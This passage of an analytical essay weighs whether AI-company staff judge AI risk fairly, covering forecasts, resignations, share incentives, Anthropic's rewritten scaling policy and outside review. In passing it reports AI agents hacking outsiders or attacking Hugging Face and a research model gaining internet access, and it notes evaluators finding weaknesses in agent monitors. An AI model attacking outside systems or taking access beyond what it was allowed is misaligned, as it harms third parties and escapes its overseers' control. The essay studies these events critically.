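A high estimate of the risk can even strengthen the case for building. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company believes its extra care would cut any system's risk by a third. By its reckoning, building first would lower the risk by one percentage point if a rival's system would carry a 3 per cent risk, and by ten points if the rival's system would carry a 30 per cent risk. People who are more afraid of AI therefore have more reason to want a careful developer to build it, and they can easily conclude that they should be that developer. If the company's extra care in fact makes no difference, it has overestimated the benefit of building first by one point in the first case and by ten in the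 second.

The same fear also makes stopping everyone more valuable, because an agreement that kept anyone from building the riskier system would remove all 30 points of risk. Whether a high estimate favours building or stopping therefore depends on the race premise, and insiders have no special knowledge of whether a treaty with China is possible.

Several insiders say their colleagues reason this way. Nolan reports Coxon's view that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they expect every rival to be less responsible. Marks says companies keep building partly because they fear less responsible competitors and partly because of commercial pressure. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead. If he is right, self-interest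 and group loyalty may distort insiders' estimates of their rivals more than their estimates of AI's danger. A survey could test this by asking staff whether the risk would rise or fall if their own employer closed.

### How accurate insiders have been

No AI catastrophe on the scale Hubinger fears has happened, so nobody has a track record of predicting one. The nearest evidence is how well people have predicted AI's progress.

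The Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions by company leaders that included dates. In December 2024 Musk said it was "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. That did not happen, but it is hard to say he was wrong because he only called it likely. In January 2025 Amodei predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, so his deadline is the end of 2027. In May 2025 he said that AI could raise unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. LEAP's median expert instead expected white-collar employment to grow by 2 per cent by 2030.

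Company leaders have predicted progress in mathematics better than the panel has. In March 2025 Anthropic said that by 2027 AI would match Nobel prizewinners in most disciplines, including mathematics. That same year, LEAP's median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the hardest in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at 30 per cent or less. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, and Live Science reported that AI agents had found it in 88 hours. This early result doesn't prove the panel's forecast wrong, but it fits Anthropic's prediction much better.

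The panel may also have been too cautious about software. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. In a survey from April and May 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

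Although company leaders stood to gain if people believed their predictions of fast progress, the predictions were right on these measures. But the leaders had seen models that most of the panel had not, and they could help make their predictions come true by spending more on training. Neither advantage helps much in predicting whether people will keep control of superintelligence.

Past accuracy also doesn't settle whose estimate of the risk to trust. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the subject experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on the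 38 shorter-term questions that had answers by mid-2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all subject experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. When well-informed people differ by a factor of more than 150, a company's estimate that it lowers the risk by a few percentage points deserves very little confidence, even if its staff made it honestly.

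### People who left

Bengio has given one of the few first-hand accounts of motivated reasoning about AI risk. He says heிlong played down the arguments of colleagues who thought AI unsafe, because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself any catastrophic risk was remote and somebody else would find a fix in time. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, he realised AI was much more advanced than he had assumed, and he could no longer keep telling himself this.

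Bengio was mainly a university professor in those years. He says that he believed what he needed to believe in order to keep doing work he loved, so people may reason this way even if they own no shares. But he is describing his past reasoning from memory, and people who change their minds may remember their old reasoning as worse than it was. His case also differs from Hubinger's because Bengio underrated the danger, and no one could accuse Hubinger of that.

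In an interview with *Time*, which Bengio quotes, Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among his colleagues. They had accepted that the race was happening and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible, even if they thought there was a decent chance of losing control altogether. This applies the race premise to one person's career. Each employee may be right that resigning would change little, just as each of Glover's bandits was right that nobody would miss one bean. But according to Nolan, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow down automated AI development.

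Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares. His resignation is therefore a costly signal of sincerity, because someone who was insincere would be unlikely to give up the shares. He also criticised OpenAI, in which he still owns shares, saying its staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". But four months is a short time to judge a company. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its rivals, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it do so later.

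About ten days before Coxon's announcement, Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to put too little effort into safety. He thinks luck is part of the reason Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He thinks even holding AI progress at its present pace could be a win, and he is optimistic about the technical means of doing so. But he thinks political will is missing, as is legal protection for companies that might break competition law by agreeing to hold back together.

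Benton doubts that politicians will act while only the companies can see what is happening at the frontier of AI. He writes that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, and he wants to show that independent checks are possible. He has an interest in such checks because his new employer carries them out, but he probably took the job because he already believed in them.

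David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, criticised the company more directly. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", and that this no longer works now that AI is so capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him as saying the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He thinks AI companies should copy nuclear power plants, which have layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

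Robinson's testimony bears on whether a developer will keep its standards under pressure, because he describes how OpenAI behaves now, whereas Coxon was mostly making a forecast. But Robinson's central judgement is that OpenAI takes less care than it needs to, and another member of the same team might disagree about how much care is needed.

In *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Vendrov (2026) recalls a "fear-greed complex" that paralysed him when he worked at Anthropic three years earlier. He thinks people there will generally do whatever increases the company's power, so long as it doesn't make them look like the bad guys. By this he means that they want to look good to themselves, to one another and to the thinkers they admire, not that they are fooling the public, and he says the company has made serious sacrifices for this. Some of the essay is imaginative, including a scene in which the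 founders decide in a dusty tent to start the company, but he was in a position to observe whether Anthropic's policy staff aimed to be the US government's most trusted adviser on AI, as he claims they did.

These critics speak well of their former colleagues. Robinson describes his as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. Benton says many safety researchers at AI companies want to do what is right for the world. Vendrov thinks many individuals at Anthropic are wholeheartedly pursuing the good. People who have just left a company in protest have little reason to flatter it, so their praise is better evidence that the staff are sincere than anything the companies could say.

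### People who stayed or joined

Carlsmith joined Anthropic believing that AI has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. Hubinger, who stayed, and Benton, who left, hold similarly grim views. So people who stay and people who leave can both believe that AI is extremely dangerous. They mostly disagree about what one company, or one person, can do about it.

When he announced his move, Carlsmith explained how he hoped to keep his judgement independent. He said he would arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic and wouldn't be hurt much if its shares lost their value. He agreed with the company in advance that he would need its approval only for writing about his own work there. He could publish anything else, including on AI, if he made clear he was speaking for himself. He said he would regard any failure of this arrangement as a strong reason to leave.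 He also planned to keep in touch with people with a variety of views on AI.

Carlsmith published his main beliefs about AI before he had a stake in Anthropic, so outsiders can compare them with what he writes later. Most founders lack such a record. He did not promise that his views would stay the same, because he might learn something at Anthropic that ought to change them. If he grows more confident in the company, his precautions will make it easier for outsiders to judge whether he has learned something or has come to think like the people around him, but they can't settle the question.

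In the comments on Carlsmith's post, a reader asked why he would accept shares at all. His job was to help design Claude's character, and he could lose a great deal of money if he concluded that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that he had a conflict of interest. He said the sums were too large to turn down casually, because he could give the money away, fund his own projects or support a family. He planned to take the shares for the time being and keep thinking about it.

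Another Anthropic employee replied that owning shares "doesn't affect my decisionmaking that much". This person had argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and could not remember thinking about the shares while doing so. They thought their colleagues, their secure and high-status job and the pleasure of having inside knowledge distorted their judgement far more than the shares did. They also accepted that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it.

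In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, giving advisers a share in the client's gains made no detectable difference to their bias, but the advisers greatly underestimated how biased they were. The employee may therefore be right that the shares matter less than the colleagues do, but failing to notice an influence is poor evidence that it is small.

Some staff have promised to give their shares away. In the same discussion, one described a legally binding pledge to give half to charity and said that Anthropic adds to such gifts. Such a pledge is good evidence that someone isn't working mainly to get rich. It removes less of the conflict of interest than it seems to, because the donor still wants the shares to be valuable. Someone who expects to spend the money on preventing disasters could even find it easier to believe that the company's success is good for the world.

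### Who gets heard

Several filters determine who testifies about an AI company, and they can make opinion look lopsided even if nobody is biased. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 researchers are evenly divided over whether a certain company makes the world safer. A fifth of the believers take jobs there, but only one in fifty of the doubters do, so the company has 100 believers and 10 doubters. Over the next few years, a tenth of the believers and half of the doubters leave. That leaves 90 believers and 5 doubters, so about 95 per cent of the staff believe in the company, although the field is still evenly split and nobody has changed their mind.

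The former employees the public hears from are also a selected group. In this example, 15 people have left, and 10 of them still think well of the company. Those 10 may have left for a better job or to be nearer their families, which isn't newsworthy. The five doubters are more likely to write about their reasons, and journalists are more likely to report them. The public would therefore hear nearly unanimous support from current staff and nearly unanimous doubt from former staff. Neither group is a fair sample, so the number of people who resign or stay is weak evidence of who is right.

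Contracts can also keep doubters quiet. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After journalists exposed the terms in May, Altman said he was embarrassed by them, and OpenAI released most former staff from their agreements. It also said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Anthropic had put similar terms in some severance agreements, and in July 2024 it said it was removing them.

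While such agreements were in force, the silence of former staff was almost useless as evidence, because people who had seen nothing wrong and people who had signed away the right to complain would both have stayed quiet. Silence has been more informative since then, though people may still keep quiet to protect their careers or the value of their shares.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticizing them over risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies to promise not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they mostly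 cover illegal acts, and many of the dangers of AI were not yet regulated. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

Two years later, Hubinger and Marks warned of human extinction under their own names while working for Anthropic, so staff there, at least, now have more freedom to talk about the danger. It is less clear whether they could as freely call for the company to close.

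Shares have an effect at each of these stages. They attract people who expect the company to do well. They encourage staff to stay until the next batch is due, so Coxon's resignation two months early is more telling than one the week after would have been. They also give former staff a reason not to damage the company's reputation. In the discussion of Carlsmith's post, one commenter suggested that a shareholder who calls for caution is more believable because caution would cost them money. Another replied that colleagues are more likely than the public to be convinced by this, since many people assume that talk of extinction is good for business.

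Confidentiality limits what people say even when they are free to criticise. Coxon, Benton and Robinson mostly describe attitudes and pressures, or refer to incidents that were already public. Carlsmith expected his access to confidential information to have little effect on his writing about AI risk in general. But an outsider judging a particular developer needs the details that staff are least free to publish, such as what its tests of an unreleased model found or which safeguard it dropped to meet a deadline.

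## What developers have done compared with what they said

Coxon saw no compromise on safety in his four months at Anthropic, but he feared that competition would force one later. Developers' old promises are one way to examine that fear, because the companies made them before they knew what they would have to give up to keep them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2 was at level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities without adding much real danger. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate alone. Each higher level required tighter security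 and stronger barriers to misuse. Anthropic would test for the next level whenever the effective computing power used to train a model rose fourfold. If its models' abilities advanced faster than its safeguards, Anthropic (2023) wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling".

In the same document, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It said it might loosen the rules substantially in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. In a footnote on ordinary competition, it added that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. Anthropic said this was to avoid a "race to the bottom".

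Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024 and replaced the footnote. The earlier exception was for a rogue state on the brink of causing a catastrophe. The new one covers any developer that passes, or is about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, according to the footnote reprinted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would add little to the total risk. It would also have to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. The footnote was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in May 2025.

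Anthropic loosened other requirements too. The 2024 rewrite lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its original promise to define the tests for level 4 before it trained a level 3 model. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* drew attention to this when Claude Opus 4 came out. A later update to the article added that Anthropic's web page did not highlight the change but linked to a marked-up copy that discussed it. In May 2025, the same month it brought level 3 safeguards into force, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level 3 security had to stop.

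Anthropic gave reasons for each change. It argued, for example, that the main danger at level 3 came from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, so the risk hardly changed if a few employees could steal the model. That may well be right, but Feynman found much the same pattern at NASA, where each relaxation of the rules was small and came with a logical argument. Anthropic also tightened its rules in some revisions, adding thresholds for models that could speed up AI research or help a state develop weapons. After the first year, it published a list of its own lapses, such as one round of tests finished three days late.

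### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version, dropping its promise to pause whenever safeguards fell behind. It kept the level 3 protections already in place. It turned the stronger measures it had expected to need later, such as security against theft by the best-equipped states, into recommendations for the whole industry, saying it could not commit to following them alone.

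| Version | When Anthropic promised to hold back | Effect of rivals' behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards lagged behind its models | None, short of an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | Whenever its safeguards lagged behind its models | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | If it clearly leads with a "highly capable" model, or if every close competitor can show that its own models are safe | In other cases it makes no promise to delay |

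A "highly capable" model is one that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams in sensitive fields, including AI.

The main reason given in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a collective action problem. If one developer stopped while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that it was high either. A laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Governments had moved slowly too, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the planned safeguards alone.

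Karnofsky led the rewrite and had been pushing for it since February 2025. His explanation differs a little from the company's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that he was mainly correcting design flaws, and that his low expectations of regulation were not new. He thinks the first policy did some good by getting many departments to cooperate on filters against biological misuse, which he doubts would have become as strong without it. But it required security that he saw no way to achieve in time without stopping, perhaps for years. He expects that if Anthropic stopped alone in the present political climate, it would look deluded and help its rivals raise money.

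He also describes how the promise put pressure on people's judgement inside the company. Staff knew that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could force Anthropic to stop, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. Still, this kind of pressure can lead to motivated reasoning, and it is unusual for someone with a large financial stake in Anthropic to admit to it.

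Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic made one such call when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had volunteered to do. The new policy then removed the entry-level researcher threshold and the duty to make a case that the dangers of a model crossing it were under control.

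### A broken promise or an honest correction

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so critics mostly rely on how its staff had described it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes an old exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would stop. Hubinger answered that the conditions "are very clear" and called such complaints lazy. He has since said he meant only that the policy stated the conditions, not that they would never change. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind Anthropic even if it later wanted to change course.

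Habryka accepts that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he objects that the company benefited from the promise for more than two years, because it made working there respectable among people who feared AI. Karnofsky agrees that many people took the policy as binding and that Anthropic is responsible for that, but he says he always saw it as a first draft. He had suggested escape clauses in his earlier writing, according to a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where Habryka told him that he was objecting to what other employees had said.

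Mowshowitz also notices that the 2024 footnote let Anthropic lower its standards only if a rival was at or near a threshold, whereas under the new policy Anthropic may reach the threshold first.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, were at first hostile to the rewrite but ended up mildly in favour. They had never thought it likely that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer that it weaken its commitment openly rather than keep a promise it would drop when it mattered. They also welcome Anthropic's two new duties, which are to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. But Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will weaken their commitments in the same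 way without publishing the reports.

Their defence of the rewrite weakens the case for trusting developers under pressure. If well-informed outsiders never expected Anthropic to keep its most demanding promise, the promise was close to empty talk, and they have little reason to expect Anthropic to keep the next one.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin asked what kind of company Anthropic was and listed nine things it had done in the past year, a list Mowshowitz reproduces. Anthropic had made deals for $500 billion of computing power and was designing its own chips. It was spending heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and Claude now led 26 per cent of its AI development tasks. It had dropped the promise to pause, and had written a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. It had told Congress that incidents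 in which Claude hacked outsiders came from a misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals, a statement it later walked back. The list also included the remark about doing safety from second place and a draft law.

Calvin also argued that if OpenAI had done the same nine things, Anthropic's staff would have called them proof of greed, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute.

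Amodei replied that the chips, the computing deals and the research spending were ordinary business and came before his September call for a slower pace. He defended the changes to the RSP as necessary flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter to Congress, the remark and the draft law better. He also listed acts from the same year that he said had helped safety but lost the company money or political goodwill, and he thought this list far outweighed Calvin's.

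The largest sacrifice may have been Anthropic's delay in releasing a Mythos-class model to the public. Anthropic finished training its first model of that class in February 2026, but its defences against misuse for hacking were not ready. It gave the model only to a few partners, who used it to strengthen their own security, and the public got a model of that class in June. Four months is a long delay in an industry where a new model can change the rankings within weeks. But Anthropic was ahead at the time, so the delay is weak evidence of what it would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

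Several of the other items have more than one explanation:

| What Amodei cites | What it cost | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong filters against biological misuse | Computing power, and annoyance to legitimate customers | Fear of being blamed for an attack |
| Support for SB 53, California's AI safety law | Political goodwill, when regulation was unpopular | The law asked for safety frameworks like the one Anthropic already had |
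| Support for limits on exporting AI chips | Political friction | The limits also hold back Chinese competitors |
| Refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control | Revenue | The refusal also keeps its models from competitors who might copy them |

Amodei also cited the clash with the Department of War, his June essay on AI policy, Anthropic's long safety reports, and its gift of 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. He acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision. Mowshowitz does not think any of them was a nefarious scheme, but he believes other legitimate considerations compelled the company to act as it did in several cases.

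Together, the acts are good evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety. But they can't simply be offset against Calvin's list, because the filters lower the risk from Claude, whereas the computing deals affect how fast the whole industry moves. The deals also make the company less able to stop, because a company that owes money for computing power needs revenue from new models to pay for it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but a critical essay on Anthropic's ethics and theory of change, *What could be more topical on the EAF...*, lists planning for pauses among the commitments that later disappeared from the RSP.

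### The draft law

The quarrel began in mid-October, when *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a dangerous model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and it would have overridden some state laws. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei had taken a firmer position in June. Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger than the main rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure it would be better than no federal law, given how much state law it would have overridden. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws because it was not precise enough.

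A company can reasonably ask for what it thinks Congress will pass. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) recounts that two days after Amodei's September essay, President Trump called the idea behind it a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But the RSP is a reason to hold Anthropic's lobbying to a higher standard. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on the grounds that only collective action could keep the risk low, and it had said in the 2024 footnote that it would press for regulation if it ever lowered its safeguards. Williams and Freund had already written in the spring that its efforts seemed to fall short of what its own reasoning called for. A bill that made it hard for the government to stop a model is a poor fit with that reasoning, unless nothing stronger had a chance of passing.

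On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the rewritten RSP. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, from people who disagree about much else in AI. The statement adds few new facts to Calvin's list, and the weak claim can be true even of an unsafe company. Amodei already gave the company's answer in his reply to Calvin, where he said that critics leave out what Anthropic has given up.

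### OpenAI

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. No other large developer has matched this promise. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In January 2025 Amodei predicted AI of roughly that kind by 2026 or 2027, and OpenAI went on competing. It has not clearly broken its promise, because it decides for itself whether a rival shares its values and how close the rival is. That discretion makes the promise nearly impossible to break, so outsiders have very little reason to rely on it.

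OpenAI's pledge of computing power looked easier to check. In July 2023 it promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to be used over four years on controlling superintelligence. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported, from about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that the team never received close to 20 per cent. The four years had not run out, but the pledge covered a fixed amount of computing power, which shrank as a share of OpenAI's total with every new data centre, so keeping it should have become easier each year.

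Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of the founders' emails public. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He made this argument before OpenAI existed and before he had any investors to please. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, although sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". Meanwhile, OpenAI was telling the public that it would share its work freely. The founders had privately planned to become less open years before OpenAI stopped publishing its methods, a change that looked like a response to competition. The two sides in a lawsuit choose which emails to use, so the emails are better evidence of what the founders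 once thought than of what they thought most of the time.

In 2026 OpenAI twice paused some of its training without any rival agreeing to stop at the same time, which Anthropic's leaders had said would help nobody. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Then a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It described the episode in *Managing frontier AI risk* that November. These pauses support the premise that a developer will keep its standards under pressure. But they were short, and OpenAI was reacting to a failure in its own containment, which any company would want to repair before going on. A pause that let a competitor take the lead would be a harder test.

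### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google has changed its promises for reasons like Anthropic's. In 2018 it promised not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed both promises in February 2025, and Hassabis and a colleague cited a global competition for leadership in AI, which they said democracies should win. The next month Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had told governments it would publish with significant new models. It called the release experimental and published a report some weeks later. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that Hassabis, like Amodei, had recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without help from regulators.

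It has become common for developers to make their safety commitments depend on what rivals do. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 safety framework that its use of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, provided OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. If every company may weaken its safeguards once another has, one careless developer could release all the others from their promises.

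Meta and xAI have promised less. Meta's framework, also from 2025, treats a model's risk as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model no more dangerous than one already available might pass. Anthropic ruled out that reasoning in 2023. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, citing legal uncertainty. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, then announced xAI that July. xAI later promised to finish a safety framework by May 2025 but took until August, and in between it released Grok 4 without a safety report. Counting broken promises would make Meta and xAI look too good compared with Anthropic, because they made fewer promises.

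### Scoring the promises

Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on how well they had kept promises made to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it, so some of the zeros may be due to secrecy rather than neglect.

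The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter that Musk signed, publishes an AI Safety Index. Its staff gather public documents and send companies a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts grades the companies in six areas, from current harms to plans for controlling superintelligence. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. These grades modestly support the view that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are more careful than some of their rivals. But the grades depend on the experts' judgement, and a company can raise its grade by publishing more. The institute also campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, although that gives it no obvious reason to prefer one developer to another.

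Both methods assess a company at a single point in time, so a developer that replaces a strict policy with a looser one and then follows the new policy can score well for keeping its commitments.

### Drift or belief

We would expect a company to weaken its RSP if its standards were slipping for its own benefit. We would also expect this if it sincerely believed its rivals would carry on regardless, because stopping alone would then sacrifice its influence for nothing. Knowing only that the promise got weaker therefore gives us almost no reason to favor either explanation. The details of how it got weaker are more informative.

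Anthropic only partly named the condition for a change in advance. In 2023 METR, which helped to develop the idea of such policies, suggested that developers let themselves continue if others' progress made the danger unacceptable. They would first have to exhaust other remedies, and then say openly that what they were doing was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy had a much narrower exception, and Anthropic added the wider one a year later in a footnote. By February 2026 even that condition had not been met. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it stopped while careless rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". It was acting on a forecast, which its own interests could bias more easily than a judgment about something that had already happened.

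The timing supports both explanations. Anthropic announced the change, and faced the criticism, before any model had forced it to stop. A company that only wanted to avoid inconvenience could have waited. Karnofsky argues that a last-minute change would have led other developers to think they could scrap such commitments as soon as keeping them became inconvenient. But Anthropic's leadership thought it fairly likely that its models would reach the thresholds with expensive requirements within two years, and it was already becoming hard to rule out that they had reached one of the lower thresholds.

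A company that revises its rules honestly should sometimes find that one was too lax. Anthropic has tightened several of its rules on reporting, and in April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. But it has mostly loosened the rules that could have stopped it from training a model. That looks more like drift than honest revision, though someone who thinks public reporting is effective and unilateral pauses are not would have made the same choices.

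Anthropic's new promise to delay when it has a clear lead is, by contrast, some evidence that it sincerely believes the race premise. That premise gives no reason to hurry when nobody is close behind, so a sincere believer would still promise to delay in that case, while a company looking for excuses would have little reason to. But the promise applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and Karnofsky himself says it is very hard to know how capable rivals' internal models are. A company that wanted to continue could therefore nearly always conclude that its lead was too uncertain.

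Karnofsky has a private document describing circumstances in which he thinks Anthropic should pause alone, and says he may adapt it for publication. If Anthropic published such a list now, outsiders could later check whether those circumstances had arisen and whether the company had paused.

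## What outside inspection has found

In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the report, which it showed to METR, the evaluator that Benton joined. Its central estimate there was just under two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

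The public sentence was true of Anthropic's central estimate, and the company had a reason for erring on the low side. But its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace, so it mattered whether the company said the increase was above or below that. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Karnofsky had described pressure inside Anthropic to find that its models fell short of thresholds. Such pressure would also favor a lower estimate, but one sentence can't show that it affected the report.

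METR had found a different problem in Anthropic's previous report, from February. In it, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research as "very low", partly because of a staff survey. METR (2026) objected that the survey was small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the published evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It eventually agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion, as did the absence of any public sign that the model was automating a key field. Anthropic's conclusion therefore seems to have been right, but its report did not establish it, and METR's agreement was not an endorsement of the report's reasoning.

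Evaluators have tested safeguards as well as estimates. METR's *Updates* record that a staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. That autumn, a METR employee and a colleague from another research group did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also volunteered that its filters against chemical and biological misuse had an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier.

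### How much faster Anthropic is going

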